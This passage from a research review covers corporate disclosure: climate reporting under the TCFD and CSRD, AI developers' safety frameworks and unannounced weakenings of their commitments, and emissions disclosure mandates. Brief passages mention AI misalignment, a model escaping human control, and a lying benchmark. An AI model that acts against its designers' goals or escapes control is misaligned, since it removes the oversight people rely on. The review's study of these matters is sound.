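| TCFD heading | Share of all climate text in the average filing | Extra increase among supporters, relative to the average for that heading |
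|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1% | 72% |
| Strategy | 80% | 12% |
| Risk management | 4% | 17% |
| Metrics and targets | 15% | No significant change |

The governance figure looks large because there was very little governance text at first. Measured in words, nearly all the added text was about strategy, whereas in the 2022 study most of the increase came from governance and risk management. Both studies found little change in reporting on metrics. Hejrani suggests that this is because many American companies already had to report emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, and older voluntary standards already emphasised such figures.

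These results can be reconciled with the cheap talk index, because Hejrani counted words and the index measures how specific commitments are. A supporter could write more about strategy while making vaguer promises. Hejrani argues that investors valued the extra text, because supporters' share prices did better around the filing date when climate disclosure increased unexpectedly. But this relationship held only in 2018 and disappeared in 2019 and 2020.

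Self-selection is still a problem because companies chose whether to support the TCFD. It is reassuring that the two groups' climate reporting had followed similar trends before 2017, and that Hejrani found no significant effect after moving the start date to 2014, 2015 or 2016. But a company that had just hired a climate team might have signed up and written more at about the same time, and perhaps would have written just as much without the TCFD.

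### Official counts and reviews

The TCFD's status reports count how many companies report each of the eleven recommended items. The last one, published in October 2023, covered 1,365 large companies, 90% of which reported at least one item (Leggieri, *The TCFD in 2022*, 2023). The share reporting at least five items rose from 18% for the 2020 financial year to 58% for 2022, according to the official summary of the FSB's *2023 TCFD Status Report* (2023). Only 4% reported all eleven. The average company reported 5.3 items, up from 3.2 two years earlier (Manifest, *TCFD Climate Disclosures*, 2023).

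Companies made the most progress on items they could describe or announce. The share reporting climate risks or opportunities rose by 26 percentage points, board oversight by 25 and climate targets by 24, according to IAS Plus' *TCFD publishes its 2023 status report* (2023). Only 11% described how their strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios. Difficulty is a possible explanation, as is evasion. ESG Today's *TCFD Report Finds Sharp Increase in Company Disclosure of Climate Risks* reports that 90% of companies rated that item somewhat or very difficult. Energy companies, which have the most obvious climate problem, reported the most items, averaging 6.3 compared with 3.7 for technology and media companies.

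These counts can include poor disclosures, because the software that the TCFD used for its 2019 review recorded whether an item was present and did not assess its quality, according to *Automated Identification of Climate Risk Disclosures in Annual Corporate Reports* (2021). The increase was also not due to the TCFD alone. By 2023 every member jurisdiction of the Financial Stability Board had climate disclosure requirements, guidance or expectations, or had taken steps towards them, according to a survey by the FSB (2023).

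The SEC issued guidance on climate disclosure to American companies in 2010. When it adopted its own rule in 2024, it described the resulting disclosures as "inconsistent, difficult-to-compare, and frequently boilerplate" (quoted in Hejrani). The SEC was arguing for a new rule, so it had a reason to stress the faults, but its description fits the text studies reasonably well.

Calamai and colleagues cite two sweeps of environmental claims by consumer regulators. An Australian sweep in 2022 flagged 57% of 247 businesses for potentially misleading claims, and an international sweep flagged 40% of about 500 websites. Both sweeps covered what companies tell consumers, and companies may be more careful in annual reports, where a false statement carries more legal risk.

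### The first CSRD reports

The TCFD studies mostly deal with voluntary reporting. The CSRD makes reporting compulsory and sets much more detailed standards, but there is little evidence on it so far because the first reports cover the 2024 financial year. Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026), in *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity*, applied the cheap talk index to sustainability reports from the EURO STOXX 50, a group of 50 large companies in the euro area. The median index, which measures the share of commitments that are vague, rose from 0.550 in the reports for 2020 to 2023 to 0.592 in those for 2024.

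The reports also shifted their focus from climate opportunities towards risks. Bax and colleagues found that the median report had roughly three sentences on opportunities for every two on risks before the CSRD, and about equal numbers in 2024. This was probably an improvement, since investors had long complained that companies played down their risks. Under the new rules, companies seem to have written more frankly about risk but more vaguely about what they would do.

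Bax and colleagues suggest that companies met the requirements while leaving themselves flexibility, but acknowledge that legal caution or standard templates could explain the vaguer language. With one year of data and no comparison group, they can't separate the CSRD's effect from that of other changes in 2024. They also cite some contrary evidence from New Zealand, where Gehricke and colleagues found that compulsory climate reporting improved disclosure quality and led investors to shift towards lower-carbon assets.

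Several larger reviews describe what the first CSRD reports contain. EFRAG, the body that drafted the ESRS, analysed 656 of them in July 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *EFRAG publishes initial state of play on first sustainability statements under ESRS*. Datamaran, which sells sustainability software, counted 11,208 impacts, risks and opportunities in 304 reports, or about 37 per report.

### How far to trust the labels

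All the studies that use the cheap talk index rely on a model to tell specific text from vague text, which is the weakest part of the method. Calamai and colleagues report that the specificity model has an F1 score of 77 out of 100. F1 combines the share of paragraphs labelled specific that really are specific with the share of specific paragraphs that the model finds. A much simpler program that only counts words scores 75. Models that identify whether a paragraph is about climate at all score close to 100.

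More training might not help, because people disagree about the answers. The human annotators' agreement on specificity was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Calamai and colleagues suspect that the task is not well defined.

Random errors would mostly make real differences look smaller. If the model mislabeled one paragraph in five, in both directions, a company whose true index is 0.40 would score 0.44 and one whose true index is 0.60 would score 0.56, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 12. Systematic errors are more worrying because they can create a difference that doesn't exist. If the CSRD led companies to adopt a format that the model tends to label as vague, the index would rise even if the companies promised just as much as before. Bax and colleagues also applied the model to single sentences, although its developers trained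 it on paragraphs, and a sentence can easily look vague when the details are in the next one.

The results also depend on how researchers add up the labels. In *Discourse vs emissions*, Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025) ran the same kind of classifiers on recent reports from 828 American companies. They called a report specific if more than 40% of its selected climate paragraphs were, so a report could pass even if over half of those paragraphs were vague. By that standard, they rated 77.6% of the companies specific, which sounds much better than the European results. They also found that heavier emitters were more likely to make explicit commitments, though they had expected these companies to avoid them.

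Even with perfect labels, the index would not show what a company does. A company that is replacing its boilers may describe the work vaguely because its lawyers prefer that or because it considers the details commercially sensitive. Another may score well by describing a trivial project in great detail. In the index, one specific paragraph about new light bulbs counts as much as one about closing a coal plant.

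Checking the scores against known cases of greenwashing would be a better test, but Calamai and colleagues found no collection of verified cases among the 61 works they surveyed. They recommend building one from court rulings, regulators' decisions and investigative journalism.

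## Text studies of AI safety frameworks and AI risk reports

There are far fewer AI safety frameworks than climate reports, so researchers can follow individual promises from one version to the next instead of counting labels across thousands of documents. Most of these studies date from 2026, and only a few revised frameworks have appeared since SB 53 took effect.

### Promises that change between versions

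Developers revise their frameworks often, and Anthropic alone has published nine versions since 2023. A new version may strengthen, weaken or drop a promise. Few readers will compare two long documents line by line, so most depend on the developer's account of the changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much those readers would miss.

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of AI developers' safety frameworks. Twelve developers had published a framework, and seven of them had issued more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether the wording is as firm as "must" or as loose as "may". A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds, how much the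 developer discloses, or what follows from a test result.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. There were three possible answers:

- Announced: Meta used to rule out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. It now allows release if mitigations reduce the risk enough, and it said so in its changelog.
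- Partially announced: Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the reviews would be less frequent.
- Silent: OpenAI had promised to keep enabling external research and government access when it released models. Only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remains, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the change.

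The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. The strict version counts partial announcements as silent and the lenient version does not:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Zhu found that developers announced 36% of 392 material changes in eight revisions, mentioned only the topic of another 34% and left out the remaining 30%. The strict rate counts both the changes left out and those mentioned only by topic, which gives 64%. The lenient rate counts only the changes left out, which gives 30%. Both rates exclude the other four revisions, all by xAI, because it published no account of any of them.

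The percentages depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. If a changelog mentions a section in which three commitments have changed, the reader may miss all three. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Longer accounts were not much better. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy, and the strict rate was 67%. Google DeepMind's list of six items, in 358 words, had the lowest rate, 48%. A redline is a marked-up copy that shows every edit, but readers still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic (2026) provides redlines for most of its recent versions, though not for 3.0, which it describes as a comprehensive rewrite. Readers can miss changes even when a redline exists. In 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the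 company might have abandoned an early promise about its next tier of safeguards. The outlet later clarified that Anthropic's version-history page did not highlight the change, but that a redline linked there discussed it.

Developers also replaced nine files without giving them a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from its description of the models its framework covers. As a result, the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the most advanced ones.

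### Which changes go unannounced

Zhu found that 75% of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Relocated commitments now appear only in another document or as a recommendation. The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, slightly under half of all material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. A promise to publish another report may be worth much less than a promise not to release a dangerous model. Nobody has weighed the new commitments against the old ones, so it is hard to say whether the frameworks became weaker overall.

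Developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, although some of these contained only two or four strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the rates were 33% and 30%, not a significant difference. Developers were therefore about equally likely to omit both kinds of change altogether, but when they weakened a commitment, they were more likely to mention its topic without making the change clear.

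For example, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The later version has only "from historical rates". DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Zhu argues that this pattern fits decoupling, because organisations tend to display what they add and say less about what they loosen. Selective disclosure seems a closer description, because Zhu compared policies only with other policies, not with practice.

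The coding is the weakest part of the study. Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the first pass under Zhu's direction, and Claude models did all the independent recoding. Zhu made the final decisions, and no other person coded the texts. The models agreed well on which changes were material, but less well on whether the developer had announced them. On that question, agreement between two further Claude models and Zhu's codes was only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Models from one family may also share blind spots, and Anthropic is one of the companies under study.

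When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict figure looks fairly reliable, while the lenient one depends heavily on how the coder judges borderline cases. Zhu has published the documents and codes, so other researchers can check them. No similar study covers other corporate policies, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

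### One document for the law and another for the public

Anthropic already had a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, when SB 53 became law. In December 2025 it published a second, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that this made Anthropic the first major developer to explain how it would comply with the law. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company would use the new framework for SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and set out what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that differs from the legal requirements.

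OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its SB 53 framework and its public summary under the EU Code of Practice. The company still uses its older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

SB 53's duties to comply with a framework and to justify material changes apply to the framework that the law requires. A developer that breaks or rewrites a separate voluntary policy has therefore probably not violated those duties. It might still violate the ban on false statements if the policy misleads readers about catastrophic risk.

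Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months afterwards, in version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, it dropped its best-known commitment, to pause development or deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It announced this openly, arguing that a developer that paused alone would let less responsible ones take the lead. It was less open about some smaller changes. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that revision and found that the company's account left out 27 of them entirely, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The account also did not mention that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits into the Compliance Framework and made them less specific.

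In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worried that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They still came to view the revision fairly positively. The old promise had an escape clause, and they doubted that Anthropic would have kept the promise anyway. The new version also added regular reports on overall risk and a public list of safety goals, and it left existing safeguards in place.

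Having two documents could leave the public worse or better off. A developer could write the legally required one in cautious, general terms and put its ambitious promises in the other, where no regulator can enforce them. But if there were only one document, the developer's lawyers might remove those promises altogether.

The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's legal document, the Compliance Framework, is broader than its voluntary policy in at least one respect. It covers radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyber operations, whereas version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped both types of weapon and its references to cyber operations. OpenAI's legal document has a fairly firm rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, although OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

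Anthropic also seems to revise its voluntary policy first and its legal document, the Compliance Framework, afterward. It revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in the voluntary policy on May 26, 2026, and in the Compliance Framework on June 8. In July it changed the threshold for automated AI research in the same order, 16 days apart. If this continues, the law will hold Anthropic to whatever it has most recently decided, though this is still better than no legal obligation.

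The Compliance Framework includes a list of changes, which is more than SB 53 requires. But Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the website where it publishes the document, so readers can't check the list against them.

### Revisions before and after January 2026

Zhu also compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect.

| | Before 2026 | From January 2026 |
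|---|---|---|
| Revisions with a published account | 3 | 5 |
| Strict silent revision rate | 60% | 67% |
| Lenient silent revision rate | 23% | 35% |
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them (including xAI) | 78% | 72% |

The comparison shows no sign that SB 53 made developers more open about their revisions, but it is too weak to show that the law failed. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups, and Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67% while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The later group also includes Anthropic's voluntary policy, which is not its framework under the law. SB 53 requires developers to give reasons for their changes but not to list them, so a developer could comply fully and still have a high silent revision rate.

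xAI's revision of June 2026 is a more direct test of the duty to give reasons. Zhu counted 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. In one of them, xAI replaced a numerical limit with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk. The old limit was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Zhu found no public account of the revision, although the duty had applied since January. That does not prove a violation, because Zhu judged materiality for single commitments and the law applies the term to the framework as a whole. It does look like the sort of revision that California's Attorney General should ask about.

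More evidence will come soon because developers keep revising their frameworks. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), Meta issued version 2.1 of its framework in October 2026 and renamed it the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

### Risks that large companies acknowledge

Most companies exposed to AI risk do not develop frontier models and have no safety framework to study. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers 200 large listed companies from all industries, made up of the 100 largest in the world by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers searched 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, whether or not it described a response.

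A language model did the initial coding, but people reviewed every decision about whether a company had acknowledged a risk. The researchers also emailed the companies to invite corrections, though only 16 replied. This procedure is more reliable than Zhu's, partly because the question is simpler.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. The top 100 most often acknowledged discrimination (41%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35%). None acknowledged that AI might concentrate power in few hands or that competition might push developers to neglect safety.

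Saeri and colleagues compared these results with a survey of 272 experts on AI risk, who had rated how severe the harm from each risk was likely to be by 2030. The severity ratings were essentially uncorrelated with companies' acknowledgement of the risks. But a top-100 company was more likely to acknowledge a risk if its sector was more vulnerable to it, by about 7 percentage points for each extra point on the experts' five-point vulnerability scale.

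The top 100 included 13 developers of general-purpose AI. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against the goals or values of their designers or users. That gap is large even for so few companies. But the sample covers only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic both discuss loss of control in their frameworks, so 15% probably understates the share of leading developers that acknowledge misalignment.

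SB 53 could narrow this gap for the developers it covers, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping human control. It would do little about concentrated power or competitive pressure, which the definition leaves out.

Companies were more willing to describe what they do about AI risk than to name the risks. Of the top 100, 71 reported some mitigation, but they rarely linked it to a specific risk. Saeri and colleagues see the same weakness in the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a voluntary scheme in which 24 organisations reported in the first round. Reviewers found the answers general, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare. The 2026 version has more structured questions, but a company could still describe its whole risk management process without naming any risk it faces.

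### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness more broadly, using 100 indicators of what AI companies disclose about their models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues published the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in December 2025. The average score fell from 58 to 40, according to foxxelabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*. IBM came first, and xAI and Midjourney came last, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

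The fall partly reflects changes in the index. The researchers added new indicators and made several others stricter, according to the project's own website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and two of these finished at the bottom. Cooperation may also matter, because outsiders can easily miss something that the company would have pointed out. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, while the researchers compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI.

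This edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it could serve as a baseline for later editions if the indicators stay the same.

### Parallels with climate reports, and the view from inside

Some of these patterns resemble the climate findings. In the first CSRD reports, a larger share of companies' commitments was vague. AI developers have added many commitments to their frameworks, but several, including DeepMind and xAI, have removed numbers from their thresholds. In both fields, companies say the most about topics that are easy to discuss. TCFD reporters were much more likely to describe board oversight than to say how their strategy would hold up in a hotter world, and AI developers are more likely to mention discrimination than misalignment.

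AI frameworks may be vague because of legal caution, but another plausible reason is that developers are still learning how to measure these risks and may drop a number because it turned out to be a bad one. Without a common measure, like tonnes of emissions, to compare with the promises, it is hard to tell whether a developer is correcting a mistake or weakening its commitment.

None of these studies observed what developers do internally, and changes in the text can be a poor guide to it. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several lapses under the first version of its policy. It had finished a round of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In a text study, the longer interval would normally count as a weakening. The tests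 may have improved as a result, or Anthropic may have just run fewer of them, and readers can't tell which from the policy alone.

Readers know about these lapses only because Anthropic chose to report them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and there are no standardised external audits.

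## What happened when companies had to publish emissions figures

Rules that require emissions figures give researchers a fairly direct test of whether publication changes conduct, because a company can honestly report lower emissions only by burning less fuel, producing less or moving the work elsewhere. Rules that ask for climate policies don't, since a company can make its policy sound better just by rewriting it. Most studies of emissions rules use difference-in-differences, the method Hejrani applied to American companies' filings.

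### Separating the rule from everything else

Suppose a country makes its listed companies publish their emissions, and their average emissions then fall from 100 to 85. Similar companies in neighbouring countries have no such rule, and their emissions fall from 100 to 93 over the same years. Cheaper gas or a weak economy might explain the 7-point fall that both groups share. Difference-in-differences removes it by subtracting one group's change from the other's:

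(85 − 100) − (93 − 100) = −15 + 7 = −8

The estimated effect of the rule is a fall of 8 points, about half of what a simple before-and-after comparison would show.

This calculation assumes that without the rule, the two groups would have moved together and the covered companies would also have ended at 93. Nobody can check this directly. If the covered companies would have reached 85 anyway because they were about to close some old plants, the method would still give −8, even though the rule had no effect. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in the years before the rule. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but some other event could still have affected only one group when the rule took effect.

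### The UK's 2013 mandate

The most closely studied rule is a British one that took effect on October 1, 2013. It covers companies that are incorporated in the UK and have shares on the London Stock Exchange's main market, the New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq or an exchange elsewhere in the European Economic Area. From financial years ending on or after September 30, 2013, each had to include in its annual report:

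- its worldwide Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions of six greenhouse gases, converted into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent
- an intensity ratio, which divides emissions by a measure of the company's activity, such as sales
- the methods it used to calculate them

The board has to approve the report and the auditor has to review it. Directors can face fines if they are reckless about compliance.

The mandate leaves out Scope 3. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (Deng, Hung and Wang, 2024) reports that when the government consulted on including it, only 20% of the companies, investors and other institutions that replied were in favour. Opponents objected that the figures were expensive to produce and inaccurate. Supporters warned that companies could otherwise reduce their reported emissions by outsourcing.

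Much of the information was already public. The EU publishes the yearly emissions of each plant in its emissions trading system, which limits emissions from power stations and heavy industry, after accredited independent verifiers have checked them. Anyone could have added up a company's total, but only after working out which plants it owned. Many companies also gave figures voluntarily to CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects emissions data by questionnaire. For these companies, the mandate mostly put existing information where investors would see it.

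### An 8% fall that faded

*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) used the plant data from the EU registry, traced each plant to its owner, and compared 24 companies under the mandate with 104 listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. Because the registry measured emissions the same way throughout, a company could not improve its result by changing how it calculated its total.

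They estimated a regression of roughly this form:

ln(emissions) = company effect + year effect + *β* × (UK company after the mandate) + controls

The company effect accounts for permanent differences between companies, such as a steelmaker and a brewer, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect all of them. *β* is the extra change at UK companies, expressed as a logarithm. In the version that treats each plant separately, *β* was −0.082, a fall of 1 − e^(−0.082), or about 8%. Adding up each company's plants gave nearly the same result.

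Emissions fell by 10% relative to sales and by 13% relative to production costs, so lower output was probably not the main reason for the drop. Downar and colleagues found no significant change in profit margins or capital spending. Companies with many plants, in several countries and industries, cut their emissions less.

Covered companies' emissions dropped as soon as the mandate applied and stayed lower for two years, but then converged again with the comparison group's. The 8% is an average over the whole period after the mandate, so it does not represent a permanent reduction.

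Another weakness is that the 24 covered companies were all from one country and became subject to the mandate at about the same time. Downar and colleagues removed electricity, gas and heat plants because the UK had introduced an extra carbon charge on power generation in 2013. They looked for other explanations and found none, but acknowledge that some other British event could have affected the result. The mandate also introduced new reporting on wider environmental matters, human rights and diversity, which may have contributed to the result.

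### Why the same study once found 18%

*Fighting Climate Change with Disclosure?* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2019), a discussion paper from the German research institute DIW Berlin, is an earlier draft of the same study, so it isn't independent evidence on the mandate. It put the fall in emissions at about 18% over three years. A second draft, *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2020), gave a range of 14% to 18%.

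| Version | Comparison group | Years | Estimated fall | Did the fall last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 draft | Listed companies elsewhere in the EU and unlisted UK companies | 2008–2016 | About 18% | Described as permanent |
| 2020 draft | Listed companies elsewhere in the EU | 2009–2017 | 14–18% | Described as permanent, but not significant in the final period |
| Published article | Listed companies elsewhere in the EU | 2009–2018 | About 8% | Faded after two years |

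The unlisted UK companies in the 2019 draft were a poor comparison group. Covered companies' emissions were already falling before the mandate and unlisted companies' emissions were not, so the two groups' emissions would probably have diverged even without it. Compared with unlisted companies alone, emissions fell by an estimated 29% for first-time reporters and 33% for companies that had already reported voluntarily. Compared with listed European companies, the estimated fall was 16% for first-time reporters and not statistically significant for voluntary reporters.

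That difference between first-time and voluntary reporters makes sense if new information puts pressure on companies. But the published article doesn't repeat the comparison, and the difference would be hard to estimate well with only 24 covered companies.

The move from 14–18% to 8% is harder to explain because several things changed at once. The published version added 2018, by which time the effect had faded. It also allowed trends to differ by industry and controlled for national output and producer prices. Downar and colleagues don't show how much each change mattered.

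The treatment of plant closures also affects the estimate, although it probably doesn't explain the drop between versions, since the 2020 draft had already excluded plants with missing years. The published 8% leaves out plants that shut temporarily or permanently. Including temporary shutdowns raises the estimate to between 17% and 19%, and including permanent ones raises it to between 24% and 26%. The 8% is too low if companies closed dirty plants because they had to publish their totals, but if plants closed because demand for cement collapsed, the larger figures include reductions the mandate did not cause.

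### Jouvenot and Krueger's 16%

*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019), a separate study of the mandate, put the fall at about 16% in its 2021 revision. A 2020 draft reports that between 2009–2012 and 2013–2016, the average UK company reduced its emissions by 14.2% and the average company elsewhere in Europe by 3.7%, a difference of 10.5 points. After Jouvenot and Krueger adjusted for industry, country and company characteristics, the difference was about 15%. Relative to tangible assets, emissions fell by about 17%.

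Their data came from companies' voluntary reports and outside estimates, not from the verified registry, as Downar and colleagues point out. A company that changed how it measured emissions when reporting became compulsory might appear to have reduced them when it had not.

Their figure also includes Scope 2 emissions. The UK's extra carbon charge gave power stations a reason to emit less, and when they did, Scope 2 emissions fell for every company that bought electricity from the British grid, even if the company itself had done nothing. For this reason, and because of the better data, 8% looks like the safer estimate of how much covered companies cut emissions at their own plants.

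Jouvenot and Krueger provide more evidence about why companies responded. After the mandate, institutional investors reduced their holdings in high-emitting UK companies relative to low-emitting ones. High emitters attracted more media controversy about pollution and climate. Emissions within each industry also became more alike, as if managers had compared their figures with competitors' and the highest emitters had moved closer to the rest. When companies first published their figures, share prices rose for those with lower emissions than their industry peers and fell for those with higher emissions. None of these patterns appeared among companies elsewhere in Europe. This is good evidence that the pressure came from people who read the figures, although it doesn't show how much of the reduction each kind of pressure caused.

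### Did the emissions move to suppliers?

A manufacturer can reduce its Scope 1 emissions by closing its furnace and buying the same parts from abroad. The emissions then count as Scope 3, which the UK mandate does not cover. Total emissions do not fall, and may rise if the supplier burns more coal.

Deng and colleagues compared 321 UK companies with 522 companies elsewhere in Europe between 2008 and 2018. Relative to the comparison group, the UK companies' Scope 1 and 2 emissions fell after the disclosure mandate, but their estimated Scope 3 emissions from suppliers rose by 4.3%. Total emissions did not change significantly.

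A 4.3% rise in Scope 3 emissions can cancel an 8% fall in a company's own emissions because Scope 3 emissions are much larger. The average covered company in the study emitted about 24,000 tonnes itself, while its suppliers emitted about 157,000 tonnes on its behalf. The 4.3% rise therefore adds roughly 6,800 tonnes, while the 8% fall removes only about 1,900.

The study's weak point is its Scope 3 data. Fewer than 6% of the companies disclosed any, so nearly all the figures are estimates by the data provider Trucost. Zuo (2024) points out in *Scope 3 Emissions*, a critical discussion of the study, that Trucost based these estimates on what each company spent on inputs. A company that paid higher prices for the same parts might therefore appear to have caused more emissions.

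This also weakens some of the supporting evidence. Deng and colleagues found that covered companies' production costs rose after the mandate, but that the rise was no longer significant once they controlled for Scope 3 emissions. They conclude that outsourcing pushed up costs. But if the Scope 3 estimates come from spending, controlling for them partly means controlling for costs, which makes the loss of significance less surprising.

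The check on the suppliers themselves is more convincing. It uses the Scope 1 emissions of listed suppliers, which are easier to measure. After the mandate, emissions rose at 891 foreign suppliers of the covered UK companies and fell at 675 foreign suppliers of the comparison companies. Emissions also fell at British suppliers, which had to report under the mandate too. The rise was larger at foreign suppliers with a higher share of British customers or longer relationships with them. But a supplier usually has many customers, and its total emissions don't show which of them caused the increase.

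Other evidence suggests otherwise. Zuo cites the economist Arik Levinson, who found that rich countries' imports have shifted towards goods from cleaner industries and that regulation does not seem to cause the outsourcing of pollution. His findings cover whole countries, so particular British companies could still have moved emissions abroad. CUHK Business School describes a study in which American and Asia-Pacific companies shifted emissions to suppliers but European companies did not, and compulsory reporting did not seem to make the shifting worse.

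*Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions* (Tan, Luo and Su, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering mandates in 45 countries between 2000 and 2023. It found that Scope 3 emissions fell along with Scopes 1 and 2. This makes it less likely that disclosure rules generally lead companies to shift emissions into Scope 3, though it doesn't rule out that British companies did so.

If companies shift emissions to their suppliers, asking suppliers for their own figures may help. Deng (2025), in *The Effect of Customer Demand for Carbon Disclosures along Supply Chains*, studied suppliers whose customers had joined a CDP programme that requests such data. These suppliers' Scope 1 emissions fell relative to other suppliers'. But customers chose to join, and those that did may also have pressed their suppliers in other ways.

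### The American reporting program

Since 2010 the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures. The program covers individual sites, such as refineries and power stations, and does not require companies to disclose their total emissions in an annual report. Britain's rules were similar in this respect before 2013.

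*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) studied thousands of industrial facilities and found that they reduced their emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. No comparable record existed from before the program, so Tomar had to estimate earlier emissions, which makes the figure less reliable than one from the EU registry.

The study found that measuring emissions without publishing them did not seem to reduce them. Facilities improved after they could see how they compared with their peers, apparently because their owners worried about future legislation. The EPA has encouraged such comparisons, inviting businesses to "track and compare" facilities' emissions, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law.

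This is evidence against the simplest version of the internal-attention theory, in which managers act as soon as they learn their own plant's emissions. A manager who learns that a plant emits 60,000 tonnes may not know whether that is high until a similar plant reports 45,000. Investors could still matter under other rules. Tomar (2023) wrote in a blog post that the SEC's proposed climate rule might reduce emissions in a different way, because other research was consistent with greater scrutiny from investors.

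Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, looked only at power plants. The 25,000-tonne threshold left some plants outside the program, so they could compare these with plants that had to report, as Muller explains in Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants*. Plants that had to report lowered their emission rates (emissions relative to electricity generated) by 7%. The effect was stronger at plants owned by listed companies, which fits the idea that investors were paying attention.

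Some owners had plants on both sides of the threshold. Emissions rose by at least 25% at some of the small, exempt plants, according to *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. That rise may be fewer tonnes than a 7% fall at a large plant. But the reduction disappeared when the researchers looked at whole companies instead of single plants, which suggests that some owners had cut emissions mainly at plants whose figures were public. This is a stronger sign of shifting than the British evidence because it doesn't depend on Scope 3 estimates.

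### French investors and American mines

Two other studies test the same idea on disclosures other than polluters' emissions reports. France has required insurers, pension funds and asset managers to report their exposure to climate risk since 2016, but the rule did not cover banks at first. *Showing off cleaner hands* (Mésonnier and Nguyen, 2021) used records of securities holdings to compare the covered French investors with French banks and with financial institutions elsewhere in the euro area. The covered investors reduced their holdings in fossil fuel companies by about 40% relative to the others.

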